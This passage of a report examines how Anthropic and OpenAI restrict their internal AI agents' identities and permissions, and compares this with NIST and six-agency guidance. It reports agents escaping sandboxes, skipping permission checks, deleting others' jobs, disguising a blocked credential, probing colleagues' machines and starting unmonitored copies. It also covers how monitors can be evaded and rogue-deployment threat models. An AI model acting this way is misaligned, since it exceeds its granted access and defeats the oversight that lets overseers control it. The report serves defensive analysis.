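The rates apply to single exchanges, so a long session has many chances of being checked. If an agent makes ten consequential tool calls and the monitor randomly samples a quarter of them, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The prompt usually contains the earlier steps, so one late sample can reveal what the agent did before. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance falls to about 2%. An employee can therefore move her agent from the best-monitored traffic to traffic that the company hardly checks by writing her own agent software instead of using the common kind.

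Anthropic acknowledged in April that its monitoring system missed some agent use in ways a well-informed model could predict, and that a model could turn the monitoring off by simple means. It withheld the details from the public version to keep them out of future training data. The company said its protection relied to a significant extent on "security by obscurity". It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit the gaps because the model couldn't identify them when asked to guess.

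In March, METR (2026), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. That case was nearly identical to the corresponding part of the February Risk Report. METR used its own measurements of the model, outside research, and nonpublic evidence from Anthropic.

A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the offline monitoring. The monitor then in use largely withstood five of ten kinds of attack that the tester devised with moderate effort. A later version, which reasons in writing before it decides, scored 7.5 out of ten. The tester's best attack got past both versions almost every time. Anthropic has fixed some of the weaknesses the exercise uncovered and says they were all less severe than those it already knew about. The exercise measured whether Anthropic would detect a harmful act, not how much an undetected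 agent could access.

### The deleted jobs

Agents at Anthropic have deleted other people's work by mistake. In two incidents that the company disclosed in April, Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but later stages of the process failed to pass them on to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this happened because those stages focus on the most dangerous behavior.

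According to ai.rud.is's account of the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. This must be a separate case, because this time Anthropic wasn't logging the employee's use of AI and its offline monitoring didn't cover it. Old instructions led the agent to start several helper agents with a setting that skips permission checks. One helper deleted a large number of jobs, and people discovered that the agents existed because the jobs were missing.

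Anthropic believes the helper was trying to delete only its own jobs, but without a record the company can't confirm this. It now has controls that would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping the checks. Its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters when Anthropic released the report.

Under the overlap rule, each helper should have had no more freedom than the agent that started it, but the old instructions removed a restriction at the handover. The cluster also accepted an order to delete jobs that the helper apparently hadn't started. If it had let each agent delete only its own jobs, the mistake would have done no harm, whether or not anyone was watching. The blog doesn't say whose identity the agents used. If they used the employee's, she could presumably have deleted everyone's jobs too, and the agents had the same access as she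 did, though neither needed such broad permission.

The helpers also resembled, on a small scale, a "rogue internal deployment", which Anthropic treats as a route to catastrophe. In such a deployment, a model starts a copy of itself that runs on the company's systems for a sustained period with reduced safeguards and no monitoring. The copy might have its own computer chips or use privileged access to a model that is already running. In February, Anthropic rated its monitoring as weak protection against this. It hoped that staff would notice the missing computing power, which is scarce and expensive, but rated that as weak protection too.

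The ratings for monitoring hadn't improved by April, and Anthropic had become less confident that the model wouldn't try to start such a copy. The company thought it at least somewhat plausible that Mythos Preview would do so just to get around a permission or rate limit that was holding up its task. It had no evidence that the model would use the copy to do harm. In the job-deletion case, outdated instructions were enough to produce unmonitored agents that skipped permission checks, and nothing in the blog's account suggests that the first agent was trying to escape.

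### Tests and evaluations

Anthropic monitored agents less closely when it was training or testing them. In April, its offline monitoring didn't cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. A different system checked the training runs, and the company kept records of most evaluations so that staff could investigate afterward.

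That gap mattered when Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations that another company hosted. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

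Anthropic admits that its security drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It has since added a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A search of recent internal evaluations found several sandboxes where models had taken advantage of staff's setup errors, but none of these cases compromised a system outside the sandbox.

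By 31 August, the company had also extended its offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. It was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which is roughly what happened in the job-deletion case.

How much weight this account deserves depends partly on whether Anthropic disclosed its worst problems. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the August disclosures alarming but was moderately reassured overall, having expected mistakes at least as bad and less openness about them. The blogger makes clear that this judgment assumes Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst. The disclosures do include facts that embarrass the company, which makes them more credible than a list of controls alone would be.

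### The five measures

The table compares three kinds of agent at Anthropic on the five measures of access. Two of the company's statements are about specific models rather than kinds of agent. It said that it didn't expect to give Opus 4.6 more permissions than a single insider has, and that Mythos Preview can't manage access controls. Entries marked "inferred" follow from Anthropic's descriptions, but the company hasn't stated them.

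| Measure | The internal coding agent | An agent on an employee's machine | An agent on a sensitive cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity is used | Its own service account (inferred) | The employee's | Not disclosed |
| Which systems are reachable | Source code (inferred), but not production keys or accounts; the rest not disclosed | Whatever her login and saved keys open, unless a sandbox blocks it (inferred) | The cluster; the rest not disclosed |
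| Which actions are allowed | Writing code and proposing changes; the rest not disclosed | Whatever she can do, unless settings restrict the agent's tools (inferred) | Running jobs and, in at least one case, deleting other people's (inferred); the rest not disclosed |
| How long access lasts | As long as the temporary machine (inferred); its lifetime not disclosed | One hour between logins for privileged cloud identities; otherwise not disclosed | Not disclosed |
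| What needs another person's approval | Merging code | Merging code into shared codebases; access to model weights | Not disclosed |

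## What access does OpenAI give its own agents?

OpenAI's clearest public statement on how its agents' access should compare with its employees' comes from its alignment researchers. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that the aim should be a future in which agents like Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can have the same level of permissions as employees. They say this future hasn't arrived, but a footnote says it could come as soon as late 2026. This implies that, as of April, they thought agents should have less access than staff for the time being. This is the researchers' opinion rather than a company rule, and the settings OpenAI has published for Codex only partly put that opinion into practice.

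### The settings on employees' computers

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI sets up Codex for its own staff and includes extracts from the configuration files. According to David Wiesen, an engineer on the Codex team, the agent runs on developers' laptops while the model that directs it runs in the cloud. The settings therefore have to separate the agent from the employee's files, saved keys and open sessions, which may all be on the same machine.

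The first limit is the sandbox. Codex has a Full Access mode that removes all restrictions, but OpenAI's administrators allow only two narrower modes, and employees can't override that choice. In read-only mode, the agent can't change files. In workspace-write mode, it can change files in chosen folders. OpenAI's extract lists a single folder, "development", in the employee's home directory. If she keeps all her projects there, an agent asked to fix one could also change the others. OpenAI says the sandbox protects some locations but doesn't list them, so it's unclear whether the agent can read, for example, a file of saved cloud keys.

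Under its network rules, the agent can contact approved destinations freely, can't contact blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. When it searches the web, it gets copies of pages that OpenAI has stored, so it can't leak data to a live site by requesting a page there. A stored page can still contain an attacker's instructions.

The extract blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text, and allows Microsoft's login page and every address under openai.com. The openai.com entry may carry the same risk as the entry that let Claude Cowork upload files to a stranger's account, because OpenAI's API also serves outside customers and OpenAI doesn't say whether its proxy checks whose account a request uses.

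OpenAI configures Codex to store its own login and its OAuth credentials for connected services in the operating system's encrypted keychain, so an attacker who tricks the agent into reading an ordinary file won't find them there. Employees also have to sign in to Codex through ChatGPT, using OpenAI's company workspace, so they can't run it under a personal account, where the company's controls and logs wouldn't apply.

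In the extracts, the sandbox modes and network rules are in a requirements file that employees can't override. The folder list, key storage and sign-in settings are in an ordinary configuration file, and OpenAI doesn't say which of those settings an employee could change. OpenAI also tests different configurations for different teams, so the extracts may not match everyone's setup.

Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of employees had loosened their own limits on Codex to let it run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. A Python program can do almost anything its user can, so this rule gives the agent most of the employee's access to her computer. They also found one configuration file with standing permission for a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off. OpenAI doesn't say in the May post whether administrators have since blocked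 such rules.

### Cluster commands without approval

Command rules decide what Codex may run outside the sandbox. OpenAI lets it run common commands there without asking, and can block dangerous ones or require approval for them. One rule in the extract covers Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines:

```
prefix_rule(
  pattern = ["kubectl", ["get", "describe", "logs"]],
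  decision = "allow",
)
```

Kubectl is the program engineers use to control a Kubernetes cluster. The rule lets the agent look up what is running, see the details and read the logs, which it needs to find out why a job failed. It doesn't let the agent delete the job or start another. For actions, this is ordinary least privilege, since an engineer who can restart jobs gets an agent that can only inspect them.

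The rule doesn't specify which clusters or which teams' jobs the agent may inspect. Once a command runs outside the sandbox, the main limit on what it can read is the access the cluster grants to the credentials it uses, which could include every team's logs. Kubernetes also stores passwords and keys as objects called secrets, and "get" can retrieve them if the credentials allow it. The extract contains no exception for secrets, though OpenAI may have blocked access to them with another rule or in the cluster itself.

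A read-only command can therefore give an agent the means to do more than read. If the agent finds a database password in a log, this rule doesn't stop it from trying to use the password. The sandbox and network rules might stop it, depending on where the database is.

### The automated reviewer

Codex requests approval before doing anything else outside the sandbox. OpenAI usually sends the request to Auto-review, a second agent that receives the planned action and the recent context. Auto-review may approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones if it judges that the user has given enough authorization.

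Suppose an engineer asks Codex to clear out her team's old test databases. Codex finds one that nobody has opened for a year and plans to delete it. The reviewer rates the deletion as high-risk and must then decide whether "old test databases" covers this one. If it decides the engineer's request was explicit enough, Codex deletes the database without anyone else looking at it.

In terms of the overlap rule, Auto-review lets a model infer much of the task's grant from the conversation as the work proceeds. OpenAI sets the agent's ceiling by blocking some actions outright, and it hasn't published the list. If a high-risk action isn't on that list, an employee who asks clearly enough may be able to give the agent as much access as she has.

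Very few requests reach a person. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| The agent stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved an action outside it | 713 |
| The reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The reviewer approved 99% of what it saw. As with Claude Code's users, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on invented dangerous cases. It refused about 90% of actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, such as deleting data or weakening security settings. It refused 99.3% of actions that came from planted instructions to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. When they added other kinds of planted attack, such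 as destructive deletions, the figure fell to 90.2%, mostly because the reviewer rated the cases it allowed as too minor to refuse.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer can fail. People and AI systems that tried to fool it sometimes succeeded, and a model that hides its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. Actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer, and the cluster commands presumably don't either, because the rules already allow them.

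OpenAI's case for Auto-review is that without it, constant requests for approval led employees to switch to Full Access, write rules like the one for Python, or approve commands they didn't understand. Auto-review stops for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does, so employees have less reason to remove the sandbox altogether. By April, most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI was processed with Auto-review on. If many of the employees using it would otherwise have chosen Full Access, Auto-review reduced their agents' access in practice, even though it approves nearly everything. OpenAI hasn't published how many had chosen Full Access before.

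### Whose identity does Codex use?

OpenAI can see from the ChatGPT sign-in which employee is using Codex. But the cluster, the code repository and an internal document store each check their own credential, and OpenAI doesn't say in the May post whether that credential names the employee, the agent or both. The OAuth credentials in the keychain may or may not identify the agent, since a server can issue a token that names only the user.

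If Codex uses an employee's credentials, any limits on those credentials apply to Codex too. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, an older post, describes time-bound least-privilege access as the goal for researchers and developers, and restricts stored secrets to authorized users and programs. An agent using a researcher's login would lose special access when she does, but until then it would have that access even if she requested it for something unrelated to the agent's task.

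Detailed logs make up for some of this uncertainty. Codex can record the user's request, each approval decision, the result of each tool call and each connection that the network rules allowed or blocked. When security software on a laptop raises an alert about Codex, another agent reads these records and judges whether the behavior was expected, an honest mistake or something serious. OpenAI's security staff then review its analysis. An investigator can therefore tell Codex's actions from the employee's even if the cluster's log shows only her name, as long as the agent ran in software that keeps these records.

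The agent that reads the logs may see pieces of many employees' work that most of their colleagues can't, because tool results can include whatever another agent opened. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it limits this agent.

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal coding agents could access the documentation and code for its safeguards. An engineer who maintains a monitoring system needs an agent that can read the system's code, but an engineer working on billing doesn't. Even read access creates a risk, because an agent that knows what a monitor checks for can work out what the monitor will miss. Anthropic withheld details of its own monitoring gaps for much the same reason.

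### A model that lost its access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company withdrew all of one agent's access and later restored it. The agent ran on an unreleased model, built to work alone for very long periods, that a limited group of employees was using.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit of the sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it got around the sandbox and published its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only in the company's Slack. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and disguised a credential after a security scanner blocked its first attempt. OpenAI doesn't explain how the model got that credential. The model couldn't have disguised it if a broker outside the model's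 environment had held it.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and made four changes before allowing limited use again. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it, and let users see more of what the model was doing. These changes make the model less likely to misbehave and easier to stop. OpenAI does not mention reducing the systems the model could reach or the credentials it held, so the model seems to have returned with closer supervision but not necessarily narrower access.

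OpenAI tested its new monitor by replaying a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than before, though OpenAI gives no figures, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low in severity. One of the missed cases is the best available clue to whose access the agent had. After a machine it had been using disappeared, the model began looking for others for no good reason. It got into machines in its owner's namespace, the part of the cluster set aside for that employee. It also tried to get into other employees' machines but failed.

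The pattern suggests that the agent was using its owner's access, or an identity with the same boundaries. The monitor let the attempt continue, but a fixed access limit still kept the agent out of colleagues' machines. Nothing stopped it from entering machines in its owner's namespace that it had no reason to enter for its task. If it had been given access only to the machines its task required, it couldn't have entered those others, even though the monitor failed.

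In another missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before doing any harm. In a third case, the model started another copy of Codex with its safeguards turned off, for a task that didn't require it. An agent at Anthropic did much the same thing in the job-deletion case. OpenAI had written in May that employees couldn't choose the unrestricted mode, so either that rule didn't cover this model's environment or the model found a way around it.

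OpenAI reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, objects that the company based its decision to restore access on a standard that nobody had really formalized. OpenAI explained what it had improved, but it didn't publish a rule for how well the monitor had to perform before employees could use the model in their work again.

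### The September pause

OpenAI's tightest limits apply to models in training, which haven't finished learning to behave safely. It began strengthening these limits after July, when its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. From 7 August, OpenAI also required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra, a then-unreleased model, with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being checked. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a process if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it was false. This limit is a more specific version of Clinton's call for responses within minutes.

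On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration mistake to get out of an environment that was supposed to be offline and reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and internal work in which they used tools. The pause didn't cover GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI separately decided not to release that month, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In testing, Astra sometimes went ahead without permission and turned to outside tools and services even when doing so might be unsafe.

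The pause lasted less than two weeks. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October. Models in training now work in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", made of stored web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, they still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but can communicate only with authorized agents. OpenAI intends to keep them off the internet until its safeguards improve enough to justify broader access, but hasn't said how much improvement that would take.

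The employees who train these models can presumably use the internet, so the agents have less access than staff. But the limit was difficult to enforce. After July, OpenAI reduced the connections out of its training environment but kept some for authentication, logging and performance measurements. A company needs such services to identify its agents and record what they do. Business Standard reports that when OpenAI set its own agents to look for weaknesses, they found flaws that gave them limited internet access in almost every one of these services. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened its network restrictions.

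OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which announced the new arrangements on 23 October, also covers escapes from virtual machines and secret communication between agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out their having found other routes. METR and Redwood Research, another organization that evaluates AI safety, had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system the day before, according to NDTV.

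### Access that grows with trust

By November, OpenAI had organized these controls into three stages, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In the research stage, models work in sandboxes that restrict their privileges. In the internal deployment stage, employees use them for practical work. In the final stage, OpenAI releases them to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. With each move, it gets broader access, and OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's training and other controls around it. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

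OpenAI gives a model more access in stages, much as a company gives a new employee more access as colleagues come to trust her. Its strictest limits therefore don't apply to the agents doing its everyday work. An engineer using Codex can approve an unfamiliar website, while a model in training can't reach the internet at all. The review at each stage matters because a model that passes gets access to real systems.

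OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as a goal. The evidence now includes intensive attempts to break out of the training environment. OpenAI's commitments on internal deployment are looser. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May, applies risk assessment to internally used models only "in some cases", and in those cases it covers only the risk that a model gets around oversight.

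The table compares employees' copies of Codex, the long-horizon model after OpenAI restored its access, and models in training since October. OpenAI's posts on the first two don't mention access to model weights, which a second employee must approve at Anthropic. "Inferred" marks conclusions that OpenAI hasn't stated.

| Measure | Codex on an employee's computer | The long-horizon model | Models in training |
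|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity is used | The employee's for signing in to Codex; not stated for internal systems | Its owner's, or one with the same boundaries (inferred) | Unclear |
| Which systems are reachable | Her computer, approved websites, and whatever clusters its credentials open (inferred) | Machines in its owner's namespace, but not those of colleagues it tried | Tools in a closed environment, stored web pages and authorized agents; no live internet |
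| Which actions are allowed | Editing files in chosen folders and inspecting clusters; more if the reviewer or the user approves | Running commands, including some that stop other processes; the rest not stated | Browsing, operating a computer and writing code inside the environment |
| How long access lasts | Not stated | Not stated, but the monitor can pause a session | Unclear |
| What needs another person's approval | Not stated; the user or the automated reviewer can approve most requests | Not stated; the user decides whether to resume a paused session | Moving to internal deployment, which requires a safety review |

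## What do other developers disclose, and what do laws and standards require?

Google and Meta have also reported agents that did things nobody had authorized. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 such accounts from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic between July and October 2026. All of them concern training or evaluations. The writer's own tally, which adds other documented cases, probably exceeds 80. In about half the incidents, an agent reached somebody outside the company.

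An incident report identifies something an agent managed to reach. If an agent in a test gets onto the internet, outsiders learn that the developer's network rules had a gap, but not which internal documents the company's everyday agents can open, whose login they use, or whether they have fewer permissions than the engineers who run them. Incident counts are also a poor basis for ranking companies, because a developer that watches its agents closely will find more incidents. Detection can also be slow. According to TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

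Products are an equally poor guide to internal practice, because a company could sell an identity system and still let its own engineers run agents under their personal logins. Otsuka and colleagues list Saviynt and RadiantOne, which track software accounts, and HashiCorp's Vault, which can issue a short-lived identity to a running program. In April 2026, no product covered every stage from registering an agent to accounting for its behavior, and the products used incompatible credential formats. Incompatible formats are a serious obstacle for a bank whose agents come from ten suppliers, but an AI developer that runs its own agents on its own systems can choose one format and require it everywhere.

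### Binding law on agent identity

Otsuka and colleagues compared the rules of the European Union, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore. They found no federal law on AI identity in the United States, and no country that had settled who is liable for an autonomous agent's actions. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk, but in their reading it doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority, so companies have to settle that question themselves.

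Several of the measures in the comparison concern transparency, such as the AI Act's disclosure duties and China's rules on labeling AI-generated content. Labeling content does not affect which servers an internal agent can access. Japan's AI Promotion Act imposes no binding obligations. Two documents from Singapore are more relevant, though neither is a statute: a governance framework for agents from January 2026 and an earlier security addendum that covers authentication and the risk of one agent impersonating another.

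A law can affect internal agents without mentioning identity. For example, a duty to report cybersecurity incidents can apply when an agent breaks into another company's system, just as it would if an employee had done so. But this duty applies only after an incident and doesn't limit the agent's permissions beforehand. Most of the detailed advice on how many permissions an agent should have comes from voluntary guidance.

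### The six-agency guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the most detailed official text on agents' access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the American agencies CISA and NSA and the national cybersecurity centers of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organizations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. An AI company that runs its own agents does all four, so the guidance covers internal agents, although the agencies don't discuss them separately.

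On identity, the agencies are unambiguous. Developers should build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. Suppose an agent wants to restart a failed computing job. Taken together, the recommendations would produce roughly this sequence:

1. The agent and the cluster each prove their identity to the other with a certificate.
2. The cluster looks for the agent's key in a registry of approved agents and refuses any key that isn't there.
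3. A central service checks whether the agent's role allows a restart. It checks again at the next request, so the agent can't rely on an old approval.
4. If the company classes a restart as high-impact, a person approves it and the agent receives a credential at that moment.
5. The credential expires when the job is complete.

The registry needs constant updating, and the agencies want companies to compare it periodically with the agents that are actually running. Anthropic had about 30,000 research and engineering agents at work at any one time in August. If each ran for an hour, a figure made up for illustration, the registry would gain 720,000 entries a day and lose as many. That is too many to handle by hand, so the software that starts and stops agents would also have to add and remove their entries.

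The agencies tell companies to limit an agent's privileges to "the minimum required for its task", which is stricter than limiting them to what an employee has. Anthropic wrote in February that it didn't expect to give Claude Opus 4.6 higher permissions than a single insider has. An agent with all of an insider's permissions would be within that limit, but if it were fixing one bug in a billing program, it would fail the agencies' test, because an insider's permissions cover a whole job and the bug needs only a few.

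However, a task may require more access than the agent's user has, such as logs the user can't open. The agencies' main rule would allow this, but one of their examples suggests that the user's access should also be a limit. They describe a calendar bot as too powerful if it can see everyone's meetings and not just those of the person asking. The safest way to reconcile the two is to apply both limits, as the overlap rule does, and to treat any agent that exceeds its user's access as an exception that must be justified.

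In another example, an agent that installs security patches is allowed to write anywhere on the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs anyway because its own permissions allow it. The agencies recommend several measures that would each have helped: denying the agent write access to logs, holding every request to delete them until a person has reviewed it, and checking who is asking.

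The agencies also recommend logging every change to an agent's identity or privileges, and testing agents again when their tools, models or access change. Retesting would catch a case like Anthropic's incident-response agent, which did something new after its model changed. A review of permission changes alone would have missed this because the agent's permissions had stayed the same.

### Where developers depart from it

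Some of the guidance matches what AI companies already do. The agencies want to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and Anthropic says Mythos Preview can't manage access controls. The agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access in phases, which OpenAI does as a model moves from research to internal use and then to release.

In other respects the companies are far from following the guidance. The agencies say organizations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give it broad access to critical systems. Anthropic routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and OpenAI's coding agents have been able to read the code of the company's safeguards.

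An AI company might reply that the agencies had in mind organizations such as power companies and government departments, which buy agents from suppliers and know little about how the models behave. A developer has reason to trust its agents somewhat more, because it has tested its models, can read their reasoning and can retrain them. But it also uses its newest models before anyone else does, when it has the least experience with them. The model weights on its systems are a further reason to limit its agents' access, because they are a valuable target for theft.

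The agencies restrict agents to low-risk work, but in the same guidance they also explain how to handle "high stakes" actions by agents, with approval from both a person and several other agents. That advice would be pointless if agents did only low-risk work, so the restriction makes more sense as a starting point, with wider access to follow as a company gains experience.

OpenAI's Auto-review may conflict with the agencies' guidance on approvals. The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval, and they say a person should approve high-impact actions in advance. Auto-review can approve such an action itself if it finds the user's instructions clear enough. OpenAI could argue that the user approved the action by giving the instruction. That is persuasive if she named the database to delete. But if she asked only for a general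 cleanup and Auto-review inferred that she wanted the database deleted, a model has decided that the deletion doesn't need human approval, which the agencies advise against.

### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST proposed a project on identity and authorization for AI agents in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST has since published two blog posts based partly on those responses.

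The first, NIST's *Back to the Future*, warns companies against reviving bad habits to get agents running quickly. Most are familiar from service accounts, such as sharing credentials, using keys that last for years and granting broad roles. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. A delegation token that names both the engineer and her agent would satisfy this, and a service account with a recorded operator could too, but letting the agent use her password would not.

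Developers at AI companies commonly run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, as employees do with Claude Code at Anthropic and Codex at OpenAI. This practice is on NIST's list, and NIST objects to it because the agent can impersonate the user and gets all of her access. The company then can't prove who carried out a command, and the user may be held responsible for something she didn't understand or agree to.

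NIST accepts that people will keep running agents locally and recommends confining those agents to a sandbox or another tightly controlled environment. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but a cluster that receives the agent's commands may still record only the employee's name, so the agent also needs its own credential.

Unlike Clinton, NIST's post makes no exception for an employee who is at her keyboard. Its reasoning favors separate credentials even when the user is paying attention.

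NIST also warns that an agent with narrow permissions may find an abandoned credential and use it to get more. Limiting the agent's own account therefore isn't enough if old keys remain in configuration files and logs. The company also has to find and revoke those keys, a task that companies have neglected for service accounts. An agent may also ask its user for her password, since some tools let it ask questions during a task. If she types it in, the agent can impersonate her, however carefully an administrator has set up the agent's own account.

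Asking the user to approve each new step does not solve the problem. NIST compares this to an attack on logins in which a thief who has someone's password sends approval requests to that person's phone until they accept one to make the requests stop. An agent that asks too often could train its user to accept requests for the same reason, even without an attacker. NIST mentions "flight plans" as one possible remedy, in which the user approves an agent's planned actions together.

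NIST's second post, published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for agent identity. As Biometric Update summarizes them, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and investigators should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. The company should keep the rules about what an agent may do separate from the agent's decisions about what to try.

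Defending against some attacks requires several of these principles at once. Preventing a confused deputy, such as a shared agent that shows an intern the payroll logs, calls for delegation, least privilege, separate rules and deterministic access decisions, meaning that the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. A fixed rule that lets Codex read cluster logs but not delete jobs is deterministic, but a language model that weighs each request in context may not be. Under this principle, Auto-review could supplement fixed rules but shouldn't replace them.

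NIST's project on identity and authorization for AI agents has not yet produced a standard that companies could comply with. The project's page at NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE), *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describes the work as a potential project and asks for comments on its scope and feasibility. NIST acknowledges that existing technology doesn't fully meet every principle. Biometric Update reports that NIST plans demonstrations and eventually a detailed practice guide. The guide would help companies build the controls but wouldn't require them to do so.

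### Practices for training and evaluation

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on 16 October 2026, is the official text written most directly for AI developers. It gives ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It calls these systems "super intelligence", or SI, a term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes *Key Practices* as the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents, though NSA and CISA had already helped write the Australian-led guidance in May.

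The practices clearly cover a developer's own agents during training and evaluation. The wording is weaker for everyday internal work, such as an engineer using a coding agent, where the practices "may also apply to deployers". The stronger wording applies if the company is also using that work to evaluate the agent. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA has described the target as including high-risk systems that aren't public. That description would fit the unreleased long-horizon model that OpenAI's employees were using in July.

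The first practice is least privilege, which means developers should give agents only the access to sensitive information, systems and tools that their tasks require. Developers should route any network access through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. Where possible, they should use each machine or environment once and then discard it, as Anthropic does with the temporary machines for its internal coding agent. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in these controls. OpenAI's agents, for example, found flaws in almost every service that connected its training environment to the outside.

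The three agencies ask developers to pay special attention to copying model weights and running a model where nobody monitors it. Anthropic's concern about a "rogue internal deployment" combines the two. An agent's permission to start a new job on a cluster may therefore matter more than its permission to read a confidential document, because the job could run a copy of the model outside the company's monitoring.

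The National Law Review's account of the ten practices includes no instruction to give each agent its own identity. Under these practices, developers should define each agent's intended boundaries and scope of action, but agents with separate boundaries can still share a key. If one of them misbehaves, the developer can either revoke the key and stop every agent that uses it, or leave the key active and let that agent continue.

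The opinion piece in TechRadar makes the related complaint that the practices cover monitoring of the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but leave out the identity system and the tokens that agents present to services. A company can find evidence there that the agents didn't write themselves. The writer's company sells security services, but the point is sound. OpenAI's model disguised a credential after a scanner blocked its first attempt, but the service that received the credential would still have had its own record of the login. The six-agency guidance recommends monitoring identities and privileges, so a developer that followed both texts would cover this gap.

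The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as a significant action that breaks the operator's controls and that nobody instructed the agent to take. This definition also excludes cases where an agent follows an instruction that an attacker planted in a document, because the attacker counts as having instructed it. Such a case may still be a cybersecurity incident, with its own reporting rules, but a developer that counted only control incidents would miss many cases in which too much access made a planted instruction harmful.

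Under the practices, developers should respond to an incident by revoking every credential the agent obtained and rebuilding the affected systems. Before restarting, they should check that permission limits, monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the new controls would have caught the original problem. OpenAI did some of this in July when it replayed the long-horizon model's earlier sessions against its new monitor. The practices leave the decision to restart to senior leaders, who should approve it only if they are satisfied with the risk. They don't define an acceptable level of risk, so a company could follow them and still face the objection critics raised about OpenAI's restart, that nobody had formalized the standard for restarting.

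### Who can check?

The table compares the three sets of official advice. None of them is binding.

| Text | Does it cover internal agents? | Does it ask for separate identities? | Does it ask for minimal access? | Can an outsider check? |
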